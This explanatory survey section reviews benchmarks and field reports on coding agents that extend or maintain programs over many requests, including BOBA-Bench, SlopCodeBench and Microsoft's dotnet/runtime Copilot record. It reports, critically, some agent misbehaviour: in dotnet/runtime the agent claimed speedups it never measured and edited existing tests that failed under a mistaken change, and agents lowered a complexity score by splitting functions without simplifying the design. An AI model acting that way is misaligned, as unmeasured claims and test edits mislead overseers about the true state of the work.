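
Some failures come from faulty hidden tests. After rerunning the code for the doubtful failures, a second model classified 795 of the 4,787 failures, about one in six, as cases where a hidden test was stricter than the request's description or contradicted it. If the same share applied to each chain's first failure, the rate of real mistakes would fall from 4.6% to about 3.8% per request, and about 46% of chains would finish cleanly instead of 39%. Nobody has reviewed the descriptions by hand. The models that wrote, rewrote and audited them are among those the benchmark tests, although Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that this gave those models an advantage.

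The fresh conversations matter more. In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation going through a whole chain, so the agent could look back at what it had done. The share of chains with no failure was higher for all four models that have both results:

| Model | One conversation | A fresh conversation for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1% | 36.1% |
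| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 32.5% |

They warn that the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, and they didn't set them up as a comparison. But most regressions in the chains broke something the agent had built in an earlier conversation it could no longer access, so memory probably makes a difference. A long conversation eventually fills the context window, though, and real teams often start new ones. Some teams also have agents keep notes, as Carlini did with his compiler, but an agent is unlikely to write any if it hasn't been told that more requests are coming.

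Developers usually commit a new feature's tests along with it, so whoever changes the code next can run them. BOBA-Bench never puts its hidden tests into the repository, and it tells agents not to modify the existing tests, which is why lkml's tests were out of date. In a side experiment that started from sound code, Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier requests' tests where the agent could see them. The share of next requests that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 completed then rose by 4 to 5 points from about 94%, which removed most of the remaining failures. Some of that gain may come from names and conventions in the tests that hinted at what the next request would need. Still, a team that keeps a good test suite should expect agents to do better than 51%.

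Agents might do worse on larger programs than those in the benchmark, which are all in Python. The largest has about 34,000 lines when its chain starts. In a program of a million lines, an agent would have to search much harder for the existing behaviour that its change might break.

The models had also seen some of this code in training. Opus 5.5 could complete 19% of the sampled changes almost word for word from their opening lines, but it did no better on the projects it had memorised than on the others.

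As in SWE-bench, the hidden tests in BOBA-Bench don't measure design. Writing the same function in five places doesn't affect an agent's results until a request changes what the function does, and even then the agent passes if it finds and updates every copy.

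## Extending a program whose design stops fitting

Every chain in BOBA-Bench starts from a program that people designed, and the requests name the functions that the tests call, so agents make few design decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves those decisions to the agent and then changes the requirements. The agent writes a small program from nothing, then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new specifications, through three to eight steps called checkpoints. The paper first came out in March 2026, and the benchmark's current version has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints.

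Each specification describes only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and what it prints, and names no internal files, functions or classes. The agent sees a few examples but no tests. Each checkpoint begins a new conversation, so the code is the only record of earlier decisions.

### A search tool that outgrows text matching

In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The requirements grow like this:

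| Checkpoint | New requirement | Effect on a program built around text matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for an exact phrase or a regular expression | It works well |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | It needs a longer list of file endings |
| 3 | Find code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders | It needs a different way of matching |
| 4 | Pick out particular kinds of code element and apply automatic fixes | It depends on how the agent handled checkpoint 3 |
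| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files | It needs three new parsers, and perhaps edits in many places |

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For example, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour". Regular expressions are enough for the first two checkpoints, because the tool can treat code as plain text.

At checkpoint 3, a user might search for `save($X)`, which should find every call to `save` with one argument and report what `$X` stands for. Suppose a file contains `save(resize(img, 640))`. A regular expression that stops at the first closing bracket captures `resize(img, 640`, without its last bracket. One that continues to the final closing bracket on the line handles this call correctly, but on `save(a); log(b)` it captures `a); log(b`. Python's standard regular expressions can't match brackets nested to any depth, so the tool needs a parser, which turns code into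 a tree where `resize(img, 640)` is a single branch.

The agent can now reorganise the search around the tree, or leave the old code alone and add another branch for the new kind of rule. Orlanski and colleagues show a program in which the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines after checkpoint 5. It had a branch for each kind of rule and contained most of the program's decisions.

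An agent could have avoided this at checkpoint 1 by keeping the code that finds matches separate from the code that reads rules and prints results. This is Parnas's information hiding, and it would have confined most of the rewrite to one module. The agent didn't have to write a parser at that point, since it had no reason to expect that anyone would need one.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of structure. The first depends on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop typically adds 1. They combine this with the function's length in lines of source code (SLOC):

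`mass = CC × √SLOC`

`erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions`

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

The other measure is

`verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines`

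where "wasteful" means that a line matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once.

Both measures are proxies, and an agent can lower erosion without improving the code. If it cut the large function into four pieces, each would have a complexity of 5 or 6 and erosion would drop to zero, but the program would still make the same decisions in the same order. Erosion also doesn't capture problems like the search tool's. If the tool's checks for each language were scattered over thirty small functions, its erosion could be zero, and adding Go would still mean editing all thirty.

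### Most checkpoints fail

The benchmark grades each checkpoint in three ways. The strict grade requires every test to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated grade drops the earlier tests, and the core grade counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

None of the 15 models in the paper passed every checkpoint of any problem. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that funds the benchmark, has results for newer models. Erosion and verbosity are averages over all checkpoints:

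| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
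| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Progress among the top models has been slow. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints on the strict grade and GPT-5.5 passed 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

As the programs grew, the core rate across the paper's models dropped from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The isolated rate fell by a larger proportion, from about a quarter to under 7%. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times over the same stretch. In the paper's first version, which had only 20 problems, agents passed 0.5% of final checkpoints on the strict grade, according to TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*.

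Most of these failures shouldn't be blamed on bad design. Agents failed at least one test about three-quarters of the time at the first checkpoint, where there was no earlier code to get in the way. The hidden tests cover edge cases that Orlanski and colleagues deliberately left for agents to infer. The decline after the first checkpoint could come from the agents' designs or from harder requirements at later checkpoints. The benchmark can't separate these causes because nobody ran the later checkpoints on a well-designed version of the same program.

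The structure did get worse. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built forge, a tool for managing shared computing resources, in eight checkpoints. The tool's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The agent replaced Python's standard code for reading command-line options with its own. For each of seven options, it wrote one branch for the form `--role admin` and a nearly identical one for `--role=admin`.

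### Agents' code and people's code

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects that had enough history to check. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects.

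The comparison of levels is more convincing than the comparison of speeds, because a step for an agent is a whole new set of features, while a step in a human project is the gap between two commits sampled from its history. Early in a problem, an agent typically changes nearly as many lines as the program already contains. The verbosity patterns also come partly from wasteful code people had noticed agents writing, so agents' code was bound to match more of them than human code.

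High scores do not always indicate trouble. Hugging Face's transformers library, which the researchers class as a major project, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models. Scikit-learn, a large, mature machine-learning library, has an erosion of 0.41, above the human average.

### Telling agents to write better code

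Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts with three models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to group related functions, keep functions small, and avoid heavy nesting, needless checks and long `if`/`else` ladders. The "plan-first" prompt had it plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion more:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Strict, plain prompt | Strict, anti-slop |
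|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code started out cleaner, but it got worse at about the same rate as before, except with GPT-5.4 and the anti-slop prompt. The cleaner programs passed no more checkpoints, and GPT-5.5's passed 11 fewer. Chance could account for some of that, because each result comes from one run. The two prompts also made each checkpoint about 12% more expensive on average.

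Spending more on the same model had a similar effect. At its extra-high setting, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4.17 per checkpoint instead of $0.99. Its code was much less eroded but passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

### Whether one edit respects the code around it

Erosion measures a whole program, while *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual edits. The researchers wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with an ordinary change request that an agent could carry out either in a way that suits the project or by a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check that the program works, and a script inspects the code for signs of the shortcut. The agent must pass both.

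In one case, the project needs a function called `add`, and the requests arrive in three steps:

1. The agent makes `add` work for ordinary whole numbers, which C++ calls `int`.
2. It extends `add` to two types of decimal number, `float` and `double`.
3. It extends `add` to very large whole numbers, `long long`.

The shortcut is to write `int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }` and copy it for each new type, which leaves four functions that differ only in their types. The alternative is a template, a single definition in which `T` stands for any type: `template <typename T> T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }`. Both versions pass every test. But with the first version, a fifth type would need a fifth copy, and making `add` reject results too large to store would mean changing every copy.

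According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 combinations of model and setup took the shortcut, but its case-by-case table lists 13 that passed the tests and failed the script. Five passed both. The rest of the program already called `add` with all four types at step 1, so an agent that read it could have anticipated the later requests. Copying does little harm when each copy is one line long, but with longer functions, people forget to update one of the copies.

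Across all 21 cases, the average score was 36.2%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each working as an agent, tied for the best score at 57.1%. About 27% of the attempts that passed the functional tests failed the structural check, so a team that relied on tests alone would have accepted them. Systems did worst on the two cases about avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules, where only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded.

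These scores understate what agents could do in practice, because the tested agents could read the project but couldn't compile or run anything, and 8.7% of attempts didn't compile. Each system attempted each case once, and the models date from 2025 and early 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose situations with an attractive shortcut, so the results don't show how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work.

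The scripts are also crude. In another case, the agent has to accept a search filter typed as `status=open, priority=3` in a project that already has code for checking filters. The script searches the new code for `std::stoi`, the C++ function that turns text into a number, as a sign that the agent has written a second checker. An agent that wrote the same duplicate with its own number-reading code might escape notice. Zhu and colleagues tested each script on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses until it separated them reliably, but this works only when somebody knows the good solution in advance.

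Grading more open-ended tasks requires judgment. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores on a benchmark that adds a "taste judge" and design preferences for each task. GPT-5.5 leads on the basic measure, solving 56.8% of the tasks to Fable 5's 46.5%, but Fable 5 leads on tasks solved "tastefully", with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%. *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), which describes an investigation for the software company Earendil into ways of measuring sloppy code, found that using an AI model as a judge "rarely works". Human judges disagree as well. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that when METR had maintainers review changes their projects had already merged, they approved only 68%.

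### Whether worse structure costs anything later

Every test could pass for months while each change to a program takes more work than the last. Measuring the program's structure could warn a team of this, but only if the measures predict trouble, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

Orlanski and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They took each program at one checkpoint and looked at how the next one went. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

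| Measure of the current code | Correlation with passing the next checkpoint | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would succeed next time. Its link with cost was real but weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation, compared with about 25% for the program's length. Length may be linked to cost partly because longer programs tend to be at later checkpoints, which may be harder. Still, sloppy code might raise costs by making programs longer, since duplicated and wasteful lines give the agent more to read.

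*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran a stronger test by changing the code's structure, using four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After each turn in which the agent changed code, a tool listed the functions the agent had touched whose complexity was above 6 and prompted it to simplify them. A control group got the same reminders without measurements. The control group's final erosion ranged from 0.05 to 0.70, depending on the model. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

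The feedback did not make the programs work better. When the reports covered complexity and untested lines, agents passed 1.7 percentage points fewer of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint, averaged over the four models, and the data are consistent with anything from 3.6 points fewer to 0.1 more. One of the researchers' other analyses found a small loss, so they can't rule out that the feedback did some harm. The lack of improvement matches the paired experiments on short sequences, where agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' once their own code passed all the earlier tests.

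The result may mean that structure matters little in programs this small, or that the feedback improved the erosion score more than the design. To test the second explanation, the researchers merged every helper function that the program used only once back into the code that called it. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement in erosion remained. Total branching did fall by 14% to 21%, so the agents simplified something, but most of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones.

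Chapados and colleagues expect cleaner code to pay off as programs approach millions of lines. That is plausible, and nobody has tested it. They propose a new benchmark with long sequences of change requests, run on code written with and without feedback, to measure both correctness and cost. An experiment that could settle the dispute might go like this:

1. Write about 30 successive requests for each of ten new programs and keep them private. Some should overturn an early decision, as structural matching did for the search tool.
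2. Have the same model build the first version of each program twice, with feedback about its structure and without. An experienced programmer could write a third version.
3. Repair every version until it passes all the hidden tests, so that the versions differ mainly in their design.
4. Give new agents the same later requests on each version, several times over. Repair any failure before the next request, and count what the repair costs.
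5. Compare success, cost and the number of files changed. Check whether erosion at request 5 predicts the cost of request 25 better than the program's length does.

Step 4 matters because mistakes accumulate along with bad design in SlopCodeBench. If the versions' costs diverged as the programs grew, especially on requests that overturned a decision, the structural measures would be detecting real technical debt. If the costs stayed similar even in programs of 50,000 lines, a team could reasonably stop paying for cleaner code for the agents' benefit, though people who have to read the code might still want it.

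Running two versions of ten programs through 30 requests, four times each, comes to 2,400 requests. The newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard cost about $1 to $8 per checkpoint, so the fees might be $2,400 to $19,000, and more as the programs grew. Writing 300 specifications and their hidden tests would cost more than the fees.

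## A coding agent in the .NET runtime repository

Benchmarks fix an agent's tasks in advance and usually grade its work without human intervention, but in daily work people choose the tasks, ask for changes and decide what to keep. Microsoft has published an unusually detailed record of using a coding agent this way in dotnet/runtime, the repository at the core of its .NET programming platform. The repository has about 14 million lines in 57,000 files, including the garbage collector, the compilers that produce machine code and hundreds of libraries. The code has to run on Windows, Linux, macOS and phones, and more than 7 million developers use .NET each month.

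The record comes from *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), by the engineer who also led the Copilot runtime port. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs unattended on remote servers and submits its work as a pull request. Microsoft owns GitHub, so this is a company's report on its own product. But the pull requests are public, and Toub describes many that failed.

### What the maintainers merged

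Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, the agent opened 878 pull requests in the repository, each at the request of someone with maintainer rights. Maintainers merged 535 and closed 253, and 90 were still open. The merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's employees and 79.7% for outside contributors.

The comparison with people is rough. People kept the harder work for themselves, which favours the agent. But the agent opens a pull request before it writes any code, so abandoned tasks count against it. Of the 253 closed pull requests, 56 contained no changes, and excluding them would raise its merge rate to 73%.

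The rate also depended on the type of work. This table leaves out 26 pull requests that fitted no category:

| Type of task | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Writing tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updating dependencies and versions | 44 | 67.4% |
| Adding features | 131 | 64.5% |
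| Improving performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The size of a change mattered less than the type of work it involved. Maintainers merged 80% of the changes of up to 10 lines, 64% of those between 101 and 500 lines, and 72% of those over 1,000 lines. Toub thinks the largest changes did better than the mid-sized ones because they tended to be mechanical jobs with a clear scope, such as updating .NET's tables of characters to a new version of Unicode.

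### Knowing the rest of the program

In one successful task, the agent cleaned up 112 files. Many sections of the code were compiled only for .NET 9 or later, or for .NET 10 or later. The project had stopped building for older versions of modern .NET, so these conditions were unnecessary. The agent had to remove them and the code they had made unreachable, without breaking the files that also supported the much older .NET Framework. It added 316 lines and deleted 2,404.

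At first, though, the agent searched only part of the repository and missed many of the conditions in the tests. Toub told it to search everywhere, and it found the rest. The agents in SWE-Bench ProMax made the same kind of mistake, but it was easier to catch here. Each condition contained one of two exact names, so a search for those names would show whether any remained.

Another success depended on an example already in the code. Toub had added an optimisation to only one of the two ways .NET turns a regular expression into a fast program. The agent added it to the other by writing 306 lines of code that generate low-level instructions. Like the agents in the Bun port, it had working code that showed what the result should do.

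The agent did worse when a change had consequences outside the code it was editing. One request was to make an internal hashing function use the cryptography built into Windows. The agent's first attempt was a confusing set of conditions for different systems. It couldn't test on Windows at the time, and the change made some compiled .NET programs larger, which someone had to investigate. After more than 20 commits, the maintainers closed the pull request. Toub summarized the agent as excellent at implementing well-specified changes and "relatively poor at architecting solutions".

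In another case, the agent's code was fine, but it implemented a request that was a mistake. Someone had proposed that .NET should reject regular expressions such as `^*`, which repeat a marker for the start of a line. The agent made a neat change to the parser and edited the existing tests that now failed. When Toub read the edits, he realised that the original tests recorded a deliberate decision to accept such expressions, so he closed both the pull request and the proposal. An automatic check would have passed with the edited tests, but Toub caught the mistake because he understood why the original ones were there.

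The agent would claim that a change doubled the speed of some code without measuring it. The team now requires benchmark results for every performance change, whoever writes it, and has taught the agent to request them from an existing tool that runs tests on several kinds of machine.

Maintainers mostly kept the agent away from the repository's C++ code. The agent made mistakes there about which part of the program should free memory, the same kind of rule that caused trouble in Bun. The high merge rates for the C++ code therefore come from a few carefully chosen tasks.

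### How much people steered

The agent typically made one attempt and then waited. About 30% of the merged pull requests had no commits after the first human comment, including some that got no comment at all. Another third needed one to three more commits, and 8% needed eleven or more. Agents made 1,332 of these later commits and people made 838.

People added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, while someone other than the author added commits to 10% of merged pull requests written by people. The agent's pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's. Since the agent had more limited tasks, these figures may understate how much extra help it needed.

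Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the human comments on the merged pull requests. About 45% suggested specific code changes, and only 1.8% questioned the overall approach. Toub takes this to mean that the agent usually understood what people wanted. That is true of the merged work, but pull requests with a hopeless approach were more likely to be closed. Another 2.4% of comments asked the agent to do more, including one that told it to rename something throughout the repository because "You missed few".

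Reviewers often have to supply knowledge of code outside the change they are reviewing. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to look for this in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests across 2,034 GitHub repositories. About 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change, with a higher share in larger repositories. The program misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so people need this help too.

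In dotnet/runtime, a few people did much of the reviewing. Ten reviewers wrote 61% of all comments on the agent's pull requests, and Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human feedback. Toub worries that the arrangement would suffer if those reviewers burned out.

### What written instructions changed

For its first days in the repository, the agent could not compile the code. A firewall kept it from downloading the packages the build needed, and nobody had told it which build commands to use. Its merge rate was 38.1% before the team's first changes to the setup and 69% afterwards. Toub concludes that "preparation matters more than the model".

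May 2025 had only 24 pull requests, and the 38.1% merge rate works out to 8 merged out of 21. The rise to 69% is still more than chance would easily explain, but at nearly the same time the team both wrote an instruction file and opened the firewall so that the agent could build and test its work. Being able to check its work with a compiler and an existing test suite may account for much of the gain.

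The team kept adding instructions after that, while the monthly rate moved between 59% and 72% without rising steadily. Newer models arrived in the same period, and people learned which tasks to hand over, so the rates can't show what each new instruction was worth. Toub's examples are more informative because they concern shared rules that a compiler doesn't enforce:

- Tests should not compare the exact wording of error messages, because .NET translates some of them and a test that passes on an English system could fail on a Japanese one.
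- Tests should not use a setting called `InternalsVisibleTo` to reach a library's private code, because tests that depend on private code make it harder to change later.

The agent broke both rules less often after the team wrote them down. Before that, if a reviewer objected to `InternalsVisibleTo` in one file, the agent might remove it there but leave it in others.

DesignVerse, a Romanian company, claims that this kind of context makes a large difference elsewhere. It says two popular agents used a firm's own components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's system (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). DesignVerse sells that system, which also ran on a different model, so the comparison can't show how much the context helped.

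### More code for the same reviewers

In January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight. He estimated that they would take his colleagues five to nine hours to review, and three were still open a week later.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem across a whole company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers, who were independent of the company, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into more of them.

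Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Older repositories may have more unwritten rules for an agent to break, but they also use older technology, and the data can't separate the two effects.

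Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that people looked at fell from 89% before the change to 68% by the end, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks what happens to the extra code among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in major app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

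The usual comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these agents can't publish releases. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%. A release can also contain any number of changes, so 30% more releases could deliver much more than 30% more work. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as review and testing. Their data fit that explanation, but the study doesn't directly measure code quality, so it can't show how much of the delay came from people repairing inconsistent work.

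### What a merge shows

In dotnet/runtime, the maintainer who merged a change often knew the code well and had asked for corrections first. A merge there is better evidence of consistency than a passing test suite, because a reviewer can notice a broken convention or a poor design that no test covers. But it is evidence about the agent and its reviewers together, since maintainers merged only about a fifth of the agent's decided pull requests without further commits after the first human comment.

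METR's maintainer study comes closer to testing the agent alone. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They could accept a patch or ask for changes, but the agents could not respond. The maintainers accepted 68% of the original human patches, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

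Even after this correction, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some ignored the project's standards or were badly written, so the tests had missed several kinds of inconsistency. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, since better instructions or a round of comments might have fixed many of the patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later agents may do better.

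Merge rates are also hard to compare across settings. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub, the rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. An agent whose users check its code before opening a pull request will have a higher merge rate than one that opens the pull request first, even if the code is equally good. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85% while human review declined. Once reviewers approve more code without comment, a steady merge rate is weak evidence that the code is still as good.

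### What a revert rate misses

Maintainers of dotnet/runtime later reverted, or undid, 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Three cases are too few to show a real difference between the rates. At the other company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly as AI use spread.

These figures are good evidence that agents weren't causing frequent, obvious breakages. However, a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. In the milliseconds example, the alert that fired for every job might lead to a revert the same day, but people might never trace the skewed averages in the database to the change that caused them.

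Counting later repairs is another way to measure mistakes. In dotnet/runtime, the agent fixed a bug in how .NET decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. The fix was correct for the case in the bug report, and maintainers merged it. The developer who reported the bug then found other versions of the same problem and opened another pull request to fix them. The agent's pull request still counts as merged and never reverted.

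Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted repairs like this in popular open-source projects, using pull requests from 2025 by Copilot and four other agents. They searched for fixes in the next 30 days that changed at least one of the same files, and an AI model judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change. About 90% of the fixes it judged to be corrections were. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of those by people. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the data are consistent with a ratio between 1.10 and 2.39.

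The search is most likely to miss failures of global consistency, because it only finds repairs that share a file with the original change. Suppose an agent adds a language argument to every kind of notifier except the one in `sms.py`. A developer later notices that text messages have stopped and repairs `sms.py`. The count would leave out this repair because the agent's pull request never touched that file. It would also leave out a second copy of a function that already existed elsewhere, unless the copy caused a bug within the month.

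## What the cases have in common, and what an agent would need to work unchecked

Agents made mistakes in every case so far. The cases differ in what brought those mistakes to light, and how soon. This table compares them, with one benchmark standing for each kind of experiment:

| Case | Specification | Outside check during the work | Size | Successive changes | Human part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
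| Bun's port | The old program | Old test suite, Rust's compiler | 535,496 lines of Zig | One port, in stages | One engineer read output and changed instructions | In use, with 19 known regressions by July |
| Copilot runtime's port | The old program | Old tests, human reviewers | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 128 pull requests | One lead developer, and teammates who reviewed | In use |
| C compiler from nothing | The C language and the goal of building Linux | Compiler test suites, GCC | 100,000 lines | Nearly 2,000 sessions | One researcher designed the tests | Built Linux, could not replace GCC |
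| One large change (SWE-Bench ProMax) | Detailed task description | The project's existing tests | 11.5 files on average | 1 | None | 41% solved at best |
| A project's history (SWE-Milestone) | Requirements drawn from developers' patches | The project's existing tests | 570 lines per milestone | 14 on average | None | Best score 38%, but over 80% on separate milestones |
| Own or developers' code (SWE-Maintain) | Task instructions | The project's existing tests | 17 lines in a typical patch | 3 | None | Later tasks: 20% fully right on own code, 34% on developers' |
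| Requests nobody checks (BOBA-Bench) | Descriptions written from hidden tests | Existing tests, which went out of date | 73 lines per request | 20 | None | 51% of chains finished |
| A design that stops fitting (SlopCodeBench) | External behaviour only | A few examples | Small programs | 3 to 8 | None | 16% of checkpoints at best |
| dotnet/runtime | Issues that maintainers picked | Compiler, existing tests, maintainers | Mostly small changes to 14 million lines | 878 pull requests | People chose tasks, reviewed, and often added commits | 68% of decided pull requests merged |

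Nearly all of these agents had some outside check, but the checks covered different things. A project's existing tests check what the program already does, while a request is usually for something it doesn't do yet. Ports are an exception because the new program must do what the old one did, so Bun's old test suite covered most of what the agents were producing. GCC provided a similar check for Carlini's compiler, and in dotnet/runtime a maintainer judged whatever the tests left out. In the five benchmarks, little or nothing checked the new behaviour until the grader ran, and agents working through a series of tasks never learned their grades.

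The table therefore suggests that people can keep an agent's work when an outside check covers the new behaviour and returns its result before the agent's next step. Two controlled experiments support this. Agents that wrote Python libraries from documents did much better when they could read the hidden tests, and agents in BOBA-Bench finished more chains when they received a bare message that a request had failed.

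### Cases that fit badly

A check can show an agent that something is wrong, but the agent still has to find the cause and fix it without breaking something else. Carlini's compiler had one of the best checks in the table, and the agents still reached a point where each fix broke something else. In SWE-CI, an agent read the failing tests before every round, yet most models fully finished fewer than half of the tasks. The library-writing agents failed about 40% of the tests that they could open and read.

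Other results fit badly for the opposite reason. All ten models in BOBA-Bench finished the same 46 chains on their first attempt with nobody checking their work, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed more than half of its chains without a failure. An agent therefore needs no help on some chains, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

### Other differences between the cases

Besides good tests, the ports had complete specifications. An engineer also spent most of eleven days watching Bun's agents, which used about $165,000 worth of tokens, whereas the model fees for a chain in BOBA-Bench's early runs were $9 to $22. The table can't show how much each advantage contributed to the ports' success.

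The cases also use different standards of success. Bun's port counts as a success because people use it, but it had nineteen regressions, so a benchmark requiring perfect behaviour would have scored it zero. Conversely, some of the failed chains in BOBA-Bench probably ended with programs that a user would have found useful.

The published cases may also overrepresent successes. Companies that sell coding agents, or own companies that do, wrote the main accounts of the compiler, dotnet/runtime and the two ports. They would have less reason to write about a port that never worked after their agents had spent $100,000 on it.

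There is little sign in the best data on daily use that a program's size or age explains the results. Microsoft counted the same agent's pull requests in six of its other repositories over the same ten months. The merge rate was lowest, at 64.8%, in Aspire, which the company began in 2023. It was 74.7% in Roslyn, which contains the C# and Visual Basic compilers and has 9.5 million lines and decades of history, and 77.3% in a young project of about 100,000 lines. But people chose the tasks in every repository, and maintainers of the older ones may have given the agent only the safer work.

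### Judging finished work

To work unchecked, an agent would have to notice its own mistakes. Agents already try to do this by running tests, but in BOBA-Bench, a passing run said almost nothing about whether the hidden tests would pass. Using a second agent as the judge was little better. Cuadron and Gupta scored each reviewer with a standard formula:

`J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1`

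A reviewer that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. None of the ten models scored above 0.15.

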